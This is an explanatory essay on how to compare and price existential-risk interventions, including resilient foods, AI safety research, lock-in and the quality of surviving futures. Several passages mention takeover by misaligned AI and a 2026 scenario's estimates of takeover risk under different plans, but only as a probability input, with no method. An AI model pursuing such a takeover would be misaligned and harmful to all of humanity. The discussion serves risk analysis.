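| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of full-scale nuclear war per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
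| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss prevented by the research | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of a 10% food shortfall per year | 3% | 0.9% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss prevented by the research | 30% | 30% |

In both versions, the estimated average loss from nuclear war is 50% or less. An evaluator who counted only catastrophes with an average loss above 50% would therefore give resilient foods no credit, even though they could prevent large expected losses.

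For AI, the model combined two estimates of existential risk into a figure of about 5%. It assumed that about 500 safety researchers would be working by the time dangerous systems arrived, and that doubling their work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. Funding one more researcher for a whole career would cost about $6 million and attract others to the field. With average inputs, this would reduce AI risk by about 0.02% in relative terms, or 0.001 percentage points in absolute terms.

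In the survey version, the next dollar spent on resilient foods was 400 times as cost-effective as the next dollar spent on AI safety, compared with 100 times in Sandberg's version. For the hundred-millionth dollar, the ratios fell to 6 and 4, and resilient foods had an 84% chance of being the better choice in the survey model and a 93% chance in Sandberg's.

The two versions differ mainly in their estimates of how much smaller disasters matter in the long run. In the survey version, the expected loss per year (probability times loss) is 0.39% of long-term potential from food shortfalls and 0.25% from nuclear war. In Sandberg's version, it is about 0.0003% from food shortfalls and 0.035% from nuclear war. The estimated chance of a food shortfall is only about three times as high in the survey version, but the estimated loss from one is more than 400 times as high.

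The survey is weak evidence for the larger weights. Only 8 of the 32 researchers replied. Two of the eight co-wrote the study, and four were affiliated with ALLFED, the organisation that ran the survey and researches resilient foods. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the results towards those foods. They also say uncertainty about the far future greatly reduces their confidence, and they argue for more spending on both causes.

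In 2022, Denkenberger and colleagues estimated spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year and cited GPT-3 as a sign that AI was becoming more general. These inputs are now largely out of date, so the ratios do not show where additional money should go today.

### Whether extinction is worth zero

The value scores so far treat extinction as a total loss. The essay *Are existential risks just about humanity* distinguishes humanity's potential to create value from the universe's. If humans died out, another species or an alien civilisation might eventually use the same resources.

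Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would develop a civilisation if *Homo sapiens* alone died out. It gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no civilisation from Earth did. It says both chances are hard to know.

Suppose that both chances are 50% and that, as in the earlier adjustment for aliens, civilisations would use resources equally well and share them evenly. The table shows how much of the resources within humanity's reach would be put to good use.

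| Outcome | Resources put to good use |
|---|---|
| Humanity survives | 100% |
| A pandemic kills all humans but spares other species | 75% |
| A disaster kills all life on Earth | 50% |
| AI with worthless goals kills everyone and spreads through space | 25% |

The AI takeover is the worst outcome because the AI would also take half of the resources from any aliens it met. Preventing one percentage point of this risk secures 0.75% of the possible value, three times as much as preventing one percentage point of pandemic extinction risk. Each would be worth 1% if nobody could replace humanity.

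Greaves uses a different baseline, defining the value of humanity's future as what would be lost if humanity went extinct, so extinction is always a total loss. If the pandemic is the baseline, the AI takeover destroys three times the value of humanity's future. The ranking is the same on both scales.

Replacement could be much less likely than the figures used above. Greaves lists the origin of life, multicellular life and intelligence as steps that may each have been very improbable. If the origin of life was the improbable step, aliens are probably rare, but animals that survived a pandemic would already be past it. If intelligence was the improbable step, other animals might never develop it. The wait for a replacement would matter less, since a delay of 100 million years would lose only about 2% of the reachable universe.

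Even if another civilisation were certain to replace humanity, extinction would kill everyone alive, and the new civilisation might use its resources better or worse than humanity would.

Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, points out that if existential catastrophes are defined by a loss of expected value, preventing them is good by definition. Whether extinction is one of them depends on what would happen otherwise, so someone who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness might not count it.

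Someone who expects the future to be worse than extinction could still support work against pandemics, because the same work prevents lesser catastrophes that might make the future even worse. Suppose extinction is worth 0 units, the future is worth −10 without a catastrophe, and it is worth −20 after a catastrophe that humanity survives. A programme that lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and so makes the −10 future one point more likely, loses 0.1 units. If it also lowers the chance of the lesser catastrophe by 5 points, making the −10 future more likely instead, it gains 0.5 units, for a net gain of 0.4.

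## Improving the future that survives

Counting only the percentage points of risk a project removes can favour one that makes the future worse. In Strong World Government, the hypothetical case described earlier, forming a world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes civilisation permanently 5% less valuable, so expected value falls by about 4%. Someone who followed Maxipok would still form the government.

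The world government's harm outweighs its benefit only because the harm is permanent. Suppose humanity could last another 10,000 centuries, all equally valuable. Removing a 1% risk of extinction saves 100 centuries in expectation, while a permanent 5% loss of value is equivalent to losing 500. But if people gradually regained their freedoms, so that the loss halved every century, the total loss would be only 0.05 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or a tenth of a century. The world government would then do a thousand times as much good as harm.

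### How the unit changes the comparison

Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) compares work on survival with work on the quality of the future, starting from an 80% chance of survival (S) and a future that, if we survive, has 10% of the value of the best feasible one (F). Expected value is S × F, or 8% of the best feasible value. The table shows three ways to improve either factor by "one percent", with gains in percentage points of the best feasible value.

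| Size of the improvement | New S | New F | Gain from raising S | Gain from raising F | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One percentage point | 81% | 11% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 1% of the shortfall from 100% | 80.2% | 10.9% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 1% of the present level | 80.8% | 10.1% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 |

A point of F is worth more than a point of S because it improves 80% of possible futures, while a point of S saves a future worth only 10%.

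The ratio for one percentage point is S / F. For 1% of the shortfall, it is the odds of survival, S / (1 − S), divided by F / (1 − F), which here is 4 divided by 1/9, or 36. Both ratios depend heavily on the starting estimates. In the table below, the second row repeats the example, and the other rows cover a range that MacAskill and Trammell consider reasonable.

| S | F | Ratio for one percentage point | Ratio for 1% of the shortfall |
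|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

They lean towards the higher figures and conclude that a poor future is about 100 times as large a problem as not surviving.

The ratios in the two tables are not enough to decide what to fund, because none of them includes what money can achieve. Suppose $1 billion would raise S by one percentage point or F by 0.05 points. Spending it on survival would add 0.1 points of best feasible value and spending it on quality would add 0.04, so survival is the better choice. The two would be equal if the money raised F by 0.125 points. This break-even increase is an eighth of the increase in S when measured in percentage points, a thirty-sixth when measured as a share of the shortfall, and equal to it when measured as a proportional increase (1.25%).

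The figure of 36 is also based on the whole gap between 10% and 100%, as if people could close all of it. If people could raise F to 20% at most, only 10 of those 90 points would be within reach. Removing 1% of the reachable shortfall would then gain 0.08 points of best feasible value, 4 times as much as removing 1% of the risk. The same correction would apply to survival if some of the risk were unavoidable.

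### Dichotomy

Raising F would be pointless if surviving futures were all about equally good. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call a strong version of this idea Dichotomy. It holds that nearly all the probability lies in two clusters, one near zero value and one around some high value, and that no action can move a future out of the clusters. They accept that if Dichotomy were true and differences within a cluster were small enough, the best projects would get almost all their value from reducing existential risk.

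A world government that made civilisation 5% worse would still leave it well among the high-value futures by most people's standards, yet that loss is larger than the expected loss from a 1% risk of extinction. A project that removes one percentage point of extinction risk is sure to be the better choice only if the alternatives can't improve the surviving futures by more than about 1%.

One reason to believe in Dichotomy is that decent civilisations might keep improving until they were close to ideal. Bostrom has suggested something like this. MacAskill and Assadi take him to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of possible value would go on to achieve, say, 90%. They reply that an immortal dictator who controlled the world might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

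There is an economic version of the convergence argument. Suppose people's satisfaction is

U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral goals. Each extra unit of x adds less than the one before, while each unit of y always adds the same amount. If f(x) = 100 ln x and g(y) = y, a person spends the first 100 units of wealth on themselves and everything after that on moral goals. Someone with a million units would devote 99.99% of them to moral goals despite caring about those goals only moderately. The people of a very rich future might therefore use nearly all of space to do good.

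MacAskill and Assadi object that some selfish desires don't level off. People may want to live for as long as possible or collect star systems. A person who wants to be the richest in the world will stop once they are, but if a thousand people want this, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People's moral goals may also be mistaken, and a civilisation that filled the galaxies with temples to the wrong god would still satisfy the equation. The argument gives a good reason to expect most resources to go to whatever people want without limit, but little reason to expect this to be good.

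Another argument for Dichotomy is that value may have an upper limit, which many different futures would come close to. This works only if the limit is neither so low that the present world is already near it, leaving the long-term future little to add, nor so high that most surviving futures fall well short. A limit on total value also makes the importance of our actions depend on how much value exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilisations. If the universe already contains a great deal of life, humanity can change the total only slightly, and the curve of value is almost a straight line over such a small range. Someone who accepts the limit would then make much the same choices as someone who rejects it, except that they would care more about losses than gains. A limit on goodness also would not cluster the futures that are worse than extinction.

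The last of the three arguments is that the best uses of resources might be so much better than ordinary ones that any future without them would be nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". On their definition, the claim is true if ordinary good uses of resources produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value as uses close to the best. They warn against inferring this from the fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, since it doesn't follow that almost every likely arrangement is. Almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, for example, but factories routinely produce working cars.

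Evidence from human experience is mixed on whether the best experiences could be far better than typical ones. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that they could be. But the perceived intensity of light, sound and weight rises only with the logarithm of physical intensity, and pleasure may behave similarly. Both could be true if pleasure levels off within one kind of experience but differs enormously between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but still incomparably better than eating ice cream.

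MacAskill and Assadi also propose a thought experiment. You can have either ten years that are always as good as the best moments of your life, or a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. If you prefer the guarantee, you probably don't think the best possible experience is more than a thousand times as good as the best you have known. But you might lack the imagination, and evolution did not select humans for the greatest possible joy. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right because we could learn little from human pleasures about civilisations millions of years from now.

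They think Dichotomy fails even if the best uses of resources are extraordinarily good, because different groups may divide those resources. If the groups that make the best use of them control 30% of the reachable galaxies, the future is worth about 30% of the best feasible one. Raising their share to 31% would add one percentage point to F without preventing any catastrophe. This objection is most persuasive if there are few groups. With thousands, the differences between them would tend to average out, and it would be harder for anyone today to change the average.

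MacAskill and Assadi's other general objection is that nobody knows enough about these questions to be confident in Dichotomy. Someone who is 80% sure of it should still give projects that improve surviving futures about a fifth of the value they would otherwise have, if the stakes are the same either way. But the stakes may differ. If the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than ordinary ones, more value is at risk, and on some ways of comparing moral views this possibility would largely determine the result even if it were unlikely. They answer that the same reasoning would then favour a view on which the best uses are a hundred thousand times better, then one on which they are ten billion times better, and so on. This is a fair objection to that method of comparison, but it doesn't prove that the stakes are equal.

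### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Dichotomy can also support work on the quality of the future. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, imagines a 10% chance of extinction and, if humanity survives, a 10% chance of a near-best future. Every other surviving future is worth 1% of a near-best one. Survival is then worth 10.9% on average, so eliminating the risk of extinction would gain 1.09 points. Raising the chance of a near-best future, given survival, from 10% to about 11.2% would gain just as much. (The post puts the equivalent change at 1.9%, but its assumptions give about 1.2 percentage points.)

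The futures in this example form two tight clusters, at 0–1% and at 100%. Whether preventing extinction should come first under Maxipok depends on whether the futures worth 1% count as existential catastrophes. If they do, existential risk is 91%, and making near-best futures more likely is a way to reduce it. If they count as survival, existential risk is 10%, and someone who follows Maxipok would ignore most of the value at stake.

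Much of the disagreement between Forethought and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who replied to its paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes from a similar question of classification. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he objects that MacAskill and Assadi turned a rule of thumb into a principle so strict that only an implausibly strong form of Dichotomy could support it. He doubts that Bostrom would have accepted the principle or that form of Dichotomy.

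A lock-in is an event after which values, institutions or the distribution of power become effectively permanent. Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker claim more plausible: most lock-ins with predictable bad long-term effects would leave the future with less than 10% of the value it would otherwise have had. These lock-ins would therefore be existential catastrophes themselves, so preventing them would reduce existential risk.

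If he is right, Maxipok would miss little. If eight of every ten harmful lock-ins left 5% of the future's value and the other two left 95%, the eight severe ones would account for almost 99% of the total loss (760 of 770 percentage points). Mild lock-ins would matter as much only if they were 19 times as common as severe ones, or 19 times as easy to prevent. Strong World Government is a mild lock-in, but a claim about "most" harmful lock-ins allows for a few such cases.

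The two sides may often recommend the same work under different names. If a lock-in reduces a future's value from 10% of the best feasible value to 0.5%, Cotton-Barratt would call it an existential catastrophe because it destroys 95% of that future's value. Under Forethought's lower threshold, it counts as survival with a lower F.

Cotton-Barratt also says that showing Maxipok can fail isn't enough, because people who give it up need practical guidance that works better. MacAskill and Assadi propose working on "grand challenges", which they define as events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. The AI programme that raises the chance of survival from 72% to 72.9% exceeds this threshold more than twelvefold, and an equally large improvement in F would also qualify. But the threshold only excludes small projects and doesn't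 rank the rest, whereas Maxipok does provide a ranking, though sometimes a wrong one.

### Which worlds a project saves

The ratios of 8 and 36 assume that a rescued future is as good as an average one. In MacAskill and Trammell's earlier example, badly run worlds face a 38% risk of catastrophe and well-run worlds a 2% risk. Most rescued worlds are therefore badly run, and the average F among rescued worlds is 1.9% rather than 10%. This makes adding one percentage point to the chance of survival about a fifth as valuable as the assumption implies. Adding one point to F in both kinds of world is then 42 times as valuable as adding one point to survival, rather than 8 times.

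MacAskill and Trammell see no strong reason to expect a corresponding problem for work on quality, though their own example contains a small one. If a project can improve only the badly run worlds, 38% of those worlds won't survive to benefit. Each point of F in those worlds is then worth 0.62 points of best feasible value, less than a quarter below the overall average of 0.8.

Rescued worlds could instead be better than average if, as they also suggest, very efficient computing would make AI more dangerous and a surviving future more valuable. Suppose, for example, that there is a 50% chance that computing is this efficient. AI risk is 30% and F is 15% if it is, and AI risk is 10% and F is 5% if it isn't. Three quarters of the worlds a project saves are then the more valuable kind, and the average F of all the saved worlds is 12.5% rather than 10%. MacAskill and Trammell give this effect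 less weight because it isn't clear how closely efficient computing would be linked to either the danger or the value.

The size of the discount depends almost entirely on how much more dangerous the badly run worlds are. If the risks were 25% and 15% instead of 38% and 2%, the saved worlds would have an average F of 7.75%, and the discount would be 22.5% rather than 81%. Nobody has data on this difference in risk, and it seems likely to vary with the type of catastrophe. A badly run world is more likely to start a nuclear war but no more likely to have an asteroid heading towards it, though it might be less likely to detect one.

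### Whether an improvement would last

Extinction is permanent, but most changes to values and institutions so far have not been. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett 2025), an online debate, Mogensen argued that efforts to improve the far future by changing values and institutions are much more likely to "wash out" than efforts to prevent extinction, unless lock-in makes their effects permanent. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

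Part of the difference may come from what counts as extinction. MacAskill put the chance that intelligent life from Earth permanently ends this century at about 1–5%, and Moorhouse put the chance of literal extinction well below 1%. Both figures exclude a world where AI systems replace humans and carry on. Someone who counts that as extinction could easily reach an estimate high enough to reverse the comparison.

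Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by MacAskill, makes the longer case for lock-in. He borrows a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world locks in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply. The feature can still change afterwards. If one country came to dominate the world, its government might change many times, but the range of likely futures could be much narrower than before.

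MacAskill argues that history has been changeable partly because rulers die, can't choose their successors' values, and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, might remove all these limits. A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies of it in many places. As the working copies learned and changed, officials could reload the original to check that the copies still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

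People could also influence the distant future by living into it themselves or by designing their successors. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with digital copies of himself. A ruler who could choose the next generation's preferences would not need a secret police, because nobody would want to rebel.

Space settlement could preserve several sets of values at once. Stars are so far apart that a group might be able to defend its star system against a much stronger attacker, in which case the first division of space could last indefinitely. Brief advantages might also have lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi describe a dictator who takes power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and has AGI by the end of those thirty years.

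MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible values are spread) by about a third. He expects most of the reduction to come from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He presents this as a personal judgement, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it.

The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can all outlive their members, yet their values often change a lot. Software doesn't die either, but people keep rewriting it, and it tends to decay. Hanson thinks stable values would require not only immortality but also one power taking over the world, which he considers unlikely. He thinks even that power would probably meet competing aliens in about a billion years.

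Hanson's examples are good evidence that long life alone does not preserve values. They are weaker evidence against the AGI constitution, because no firm can consult a perfect copy of its founder, and because a billion years of stable rule would be long enough to settle most of what matters here. But an AGI that kept learning for millions of years might come to understand the words of its constitution differently, and reloading the original AGI would help only if it could make sense of a world it had never seen.

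AI also poses a problem for people who think that only extinction has a lasting effect on the future. If AI systems killed everyone, they would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own. Preventing this would not make the universe any less empty, so the reason to prevent it has to be that the AI civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill argues that anyone willing to make that judgement should be willing to judge whether one human-led future would be better than another. One could reasonably reply that the difference between humans and an AI with worthless goals may be much larger and easier to predict than the difference between two human governments. Even so, the usual case for AI safety already relies on a belief about the lasting quality of the future.

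The calculation can account for doubts about whether an improvement will last. The AI programme is worth as much as raising F from 10% to 10.125%. To do as much expected good, a project to improve institutions that has only a 10% chance of affecting the long-term future would have to raise F by 1.25 percentage points if it succeeded.

### What anyone could do

Forethought says that if the case for improving surviving futures fails, it probably fails on tractability. MacAskill and Trammell guess that this work is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these factors roughly cancel out. If the scale of the problem is 100 times that of survival, an extra dollar spent on quality would do 10 to 1,000 times as much good as one spent on survival. They conclude only that the two kinds of work deserve priority "in the same ballpark". Their caution makes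 sense, because at the lowest scale they consider reasonable, 1.9 times that of survival, the same guesses imply that the extra dollar would do between about a fifth and 19 times as much good.

The evidence that improving the future is neglected comes from comparing it with survival, which people already want. Americans' usual willingness to pay for safety implies that they would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. They won't spend that much, but MacAskill and Trammell expect spending to rise as the dangers become more obvious. Hardly anyone wants as much to see distant galaxies put to good use. Tremlett doubts the trillion-dollar figure because government agencies designed the underlying value of a life for much smaller decisions. However, the contrast between the two causes doesn't depend on the exact number.

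Weak demand is also an obstacle, because it may be much easier to persuade people that they are in danger than to make them care about something new. Some will resist. People who profit from AI systems, for example, may not want those systems to have legal rights. One company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, but rules on AI rights or the ownership of space require governments to agree. Many of these decisions will come later than the main threats to survival, when AI may be able to do most of the research and today's work may be irrelevant. MacAskill and Trammell accept that this can justify heavily discounting today's work, but they think some of it would be worth doing even if it lost 90% of its value.

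There may also be too little time, since the fields of AI safety and AI governance took many years to develop. In August 2025, MacAskill and Trammell wrote that work on the most neglected questions looks better if AGI is at least three years away. For today's efforts to matter, lock-in therefore has to come late enough for them to produce results and soon enough for those results to last until then.

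MacAskill and Trammell draw the most encouragement from the history of AI safety. A decade earlier, they were very sceptical that anyone could make progress on the risk of an AI takeover, and there were few places to work or donate. Research and new organisations changed that. They suggest starting with smaller versions of later problems, such as rights to mine asteroids, which could set a precedent for dividing up the stars, or the values that companies give to current AI systems. AI safety did develop from a speculative field into a practical one, but it is only one example, and people are less likely to remember speculative fields that made no progress.

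Many participants in the wider debate around the symposium shared these doubts. In the *Discussion Thread*, one voter thought improving good futures was probably more important than preventing extinction but much less tractable. Another was uncomfortable with shaping the future beyond making sure there is one, because visions that seemed fine a century ago would probably look bad today. Preventing extinction has the advantage that most moral views support it. Rival governments might agree not to destroy the world even if they agreed on nothing else about its future.

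In the symposium, Tyler John, who advises philanthropists, gave what he called a cynical and oversimplified version of the same worry, that attempts to change the long-term trajectory are power grabs by people with particular values. He concluded from this that changes that redistribute power only later should meet less resistance, because powerful people compete fiercely for control of the present but mostly ignore the distant future.

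Some of Forethought's proposals are meant to avoid choosing a particular future. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties on space or digital beings should expire unless governments renew them, and that countries should temporarily ban anyone from claiming resources beyond Earth. These rules would leave later generations free to decide differently from the people who wrote them.

However, someone would have to enforce the rules. Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations, or to make the world pause and reflect, could itself cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. Strong World Government poses the same danger, although its purpose is to stop terrorists rather than to protect moral diversity. A treaty that lapses by default carries less of this risk than a permanent institution, because governments that came to regret it would only need to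 let it expire.

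## Producing and reading the scores

A funder considering a temporary treaty on space or better laboratory safeguards needs an estimate of what each would achieve for the money. The usual unit is dollars per basis point of existential risk removed. Proposed prices range from about $5 million to $70 billion, partly because the people who proposed them were answering different questions.

### What a basis point is worth and what it costs

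*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Sempere, 2026) reviews several of these prices and suggests new ones. Nuño Sempere wrote it for the charity evaluator SoGive years before publishing it in July 2026, so its figures for budgets and staff are old.

A price per basis point can mean the monetary value of the lives saved, the most a funder could pay and still do as much good as the best global health charities (which save a life for about $5,000), or the cost of the best available project. Sempere suspects that people have confused these meanings and so put too high a price on longtermist projects. He once estimated that good headphones were worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him, and he would pay $6,000 if he had to. But he has no reason to pay more than $500, because excellent headphones cost less than that.

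Removing one basis point of extinction risk averts 800,000 expected deaths, which is worth $4 billion at $5,000 per death. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, it is worth $330 billion to the 330 million people in the United States alone. Even at these values, a funder who can buy a basis point for $100 million should not pay $1 billion for another until the cheaper ones run out.

The table divides each proposed price by 800,000 to give the cost of saving one person now alive.

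| Who proposed it, and when | Price per basis point | Cost per present life | What the price means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linch Zhang, 2021 | $100 million to $1 billion | $125 to $1,250 | What funders should pay, given the grants available |
| A commenter called Khorton, 2021 | $3.5 billion | about $4,400 | The price that matches global health charities |
| Sempere, 2021 | over $70 billion | over $87,500 | The same, with future people included |
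| Open Philanthropy, 2021 | $20 billion | $25,000 | A price that should still beat global health charities |
| Sempere's minimum, published 2026 | $5.4 million | about $7 | A bargain that funders should accept eagerly |
| Sempere's maximum, published 2026 | about $3 billion | about $3,750 | A price above which funders should refuse |

Khorton and Sempere both started from 7 billion people and $5,000 per person. Khorton counted the $5,000 once, while Sempere counted it for every future year at an annual discount rate of 5%, which makes Sempere's total twenty times as large.

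Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, gave the organisation's figure as $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. Sempere points out that Open Philanthropy was comparing existential risk with global development rather than looking for the best way to spend a fixed existential risk budget. The figure equals $25,000 per present life, five times the cost of saving a life through global health, so the spending is a better use of money only if future people count as well.

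Zhang, who later proposed the 0.01% fund, based his range on a gut feeling about the available grants. In 2022 he warned that the numbers were off-the-cuff and that other people might rely too heavily on them. According to Sempere, Thomas Kwa had already worked backwards from Zhang's numbers to produce his own unpublished price estimates, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence.

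Zhang and Sempere also define the basis points differently. Zhang counts any catastrophe that would permanently leave less than half of the value humanity could have achieved, while Sempere, for simplicity, counts only extinction. A project that prevented a permanent dictatorship could be a bargain at Zhang's price but have no value under Sempere's definition if it didn't reduce the risk of extinction.

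### A floor and a ceiling

Sempere finds his minimum by reasoning that people trying to prevent existential catastrophe should be glad to spend all their money to eliminate the risk. He estimates that they have $3 billion to $15 billion, and that the risk is 7% to 30% over roughly the next century. With $9 billion and a risk of 18%, for example, they could afford $5 million for each of the 1,800 basis points. His full calculation gives an average of $5.4 million per basis point.

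A higher risk estimate lowers this price. With the same $9 billion, someone who puts the risk at 30% can afford only $3 million per basis point, while someone who puts it at 7% can afford almost $13 million. A basis point is worth the same to both, but the pessimist has to spread the money over more of them. The price also rises in proportion to the money available, so a large new donor would make it out of date.

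The maximum is based on the greatest effort humanity could plausibly make against a danger like AI or a pandemic. Between 10 million and 100 million people would work for 5 to 50 years, each earning $20,000 to $200,000 a year, and would reduce the risk from 100% to zero. At the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, 32 million people earning $63,000 a year for 16 years would cost about $32 trillion, or $3.2 billion per basis point of risk reduction.

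Sempere concedes that a limit on what civilisation could spend doesn't logically bind a small donor who cares more about the future, but he still treats any price above that limit as a warning of gross inefficiency. That rule is sensible for a philanthropist with better options, but it would be a poor one for a government. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would cost $40 billion per basis point if it cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, and $8 billion if it cut that risk by 0.5. Both prices exceed Sempere's limit, although Shulman and Thornley calculate that the package's benefits to Americans alone would exceed its cost.

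### The price of AI safety research

Between these limits, Sempere places an estimate for technical AI safety research. He has in mind programmes such as MATS, which supports promising new researchers. He divides what the whole AI safety community has cost so far by the risk it has removed:

price = (people × yearly cost per person × years worked) / basis points removed

| Input | Low | High | Share of the uncertainty |
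|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk removed so far | 0.01% | 2% | 67% |
| People | 300 | 10,000 | 30% |
| Yearly cost per person | $70,000 | $150,000 | 1% |
| Years worked so far | 3 | 7 | 2% |

The most favourable inputs give $315,000 per basis point, and the least favourable give $10.5 billion. The four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so the likely range is narrower. If each input's range covers 90% of the probability and its logarithm follows a bell curve, that range is about $2.3 million to $1.45 billion. Sempere's own model gives $1.8 million to $1.25 billion.

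The last column of the table uses the same assumptions. Better estimates of salaries and careers would barely narrow the range, because two thirds of the uncertainty comes from the amount of risk removed. Sempere set the upper limit for that input at 2% because he was sure the true figure was below 5% and thought 2% reasonable. SoGive's editors suspected that the community might have removed more risk than this, with fewer people and shorter careers, all of which would lower the price. They also thought each person might cost more, which would raise it.

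The calculation also leaves out any harm that safety work causes. Sempere notes that members of the rationality community, which overlaps with AI safety, were involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the companies' success attracted less scrupulous imitators. If safety work removed one percentage point of risk but indirectly added 0.9, the net reduction would be 0.1 points and the true price per basis point would be ten times as high. If it added more risk than it removed, a price per basis point would make no sense.

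An average over past work can also overstate the effect of the next dollar. If returns are logarithmic and a field has doubled in size ten times, the next basis point of risk reduction costs about seven times as much as the average so far.

### Averaging prices

The average price in Sempere's model of AI safety research is $93.8 billion per basis point, but the median is only $26.7 million. The average is so high because the model includes cases where research removed almost no risk, and dividing by a number close to zero gives an enormous price.

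A funder who wants to remove as much risk as possible should divide a grant's cost by its expected risk reduction rather than average the possible prices per basis point. Suppose a $1 million grant is equally likely to remove 1 basis point of risk or 0.01. The price per basis point is then either $1 million or $100 million, which averages $50.5 million. But the grant removes 0.505 basis points in expectation, so ten such grants would remove about five basis points for $10 million, or about $2 million per basis point.

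Sempere also reports how many basis points $1 million buys, with an average of 0.136 for AI safety research. That equals $7.4 million per basis point, less than a third of the median price and about 1/13,000 of the average price. He warns that the average number of basis points per $1 million is not the inverse of the average price per basis point. His headline figures mix averages and medians, since the $5.4 million minimum is an average and the $3 billion maximum is a median. The average for the maximum is $6.6 billion.

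A simpler mistake affects a figure that Sempere quotes from Rethink Priorities, whose model includes a hypothetical project that reduces existential risk by 0.6% for $8 billion to $20 billion. He converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the cost should be $133 million to $333 million per basis point, about 83 times as high. This makes the project far more expensive than his median for AI safety research, rather than cheaper than even his $5.4 million minimum. If the 0.6% were instead a relative reduction in a 20% risk, the project would remove only 12 basis points, at $667 million to $1.7 billion each.

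The next table converts several estimates from earlier sections into the same unit.

| Estimate | Spending | Basis points removed | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere, AI safety research (median) | – | – | $27 million |
| Denkenberger and colleagues, one more AI safety career | $6 million | 0.1 | $60 million |
| Rethink Priorities, hypothetical project | $8 billion to $20 billion | 60 | $133 million to $333 million |
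| Greaves and MacAskill, AI safety and policy | $1 billion | 0.1 | $10 billion |

Greaves and MacAskill chose deliberately cautious inputs, which explains some of the gap between their price and the others. None of these estimates is based on a measured change in risk. The two lowest prices are close together, and both depend on a guess about how much good a community of researchers does.

### Takeover risk under different levels of effort

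An evaluator can also estimate the risk under several policies and compare the results. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026, describes an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The organisation calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's six authors, estimated how this plan and several alternatives would turn out if the United States attempted them from early 2029. The table gives his median estimates, as reported in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). Its last column shows the range of probabilities that five of the authors gave to each plan actually happening.

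| Plan | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| C+: domestic regulation also buys time | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme and use the time for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
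| A: a verified international slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |

Every score can be calculated from these estimates. For the two value scores below, a great future counts as 100% of the best feasible value and every other future as zero.

| Score | From Plan D to Plan C | From Plan D to Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute reduction in takeover risk | 15 points | 47 points |
| Relative reduction in takeover risk | 20% | 63% |
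| Survival factor | 1.6 | 2.88 |
| Gain in log-odds of avoiding takeover | 1 bit | 2.95 bits |
| Share of best feasible value | 10 points | 32 points |
| Proportional gain in expected value | 100% | 320% |

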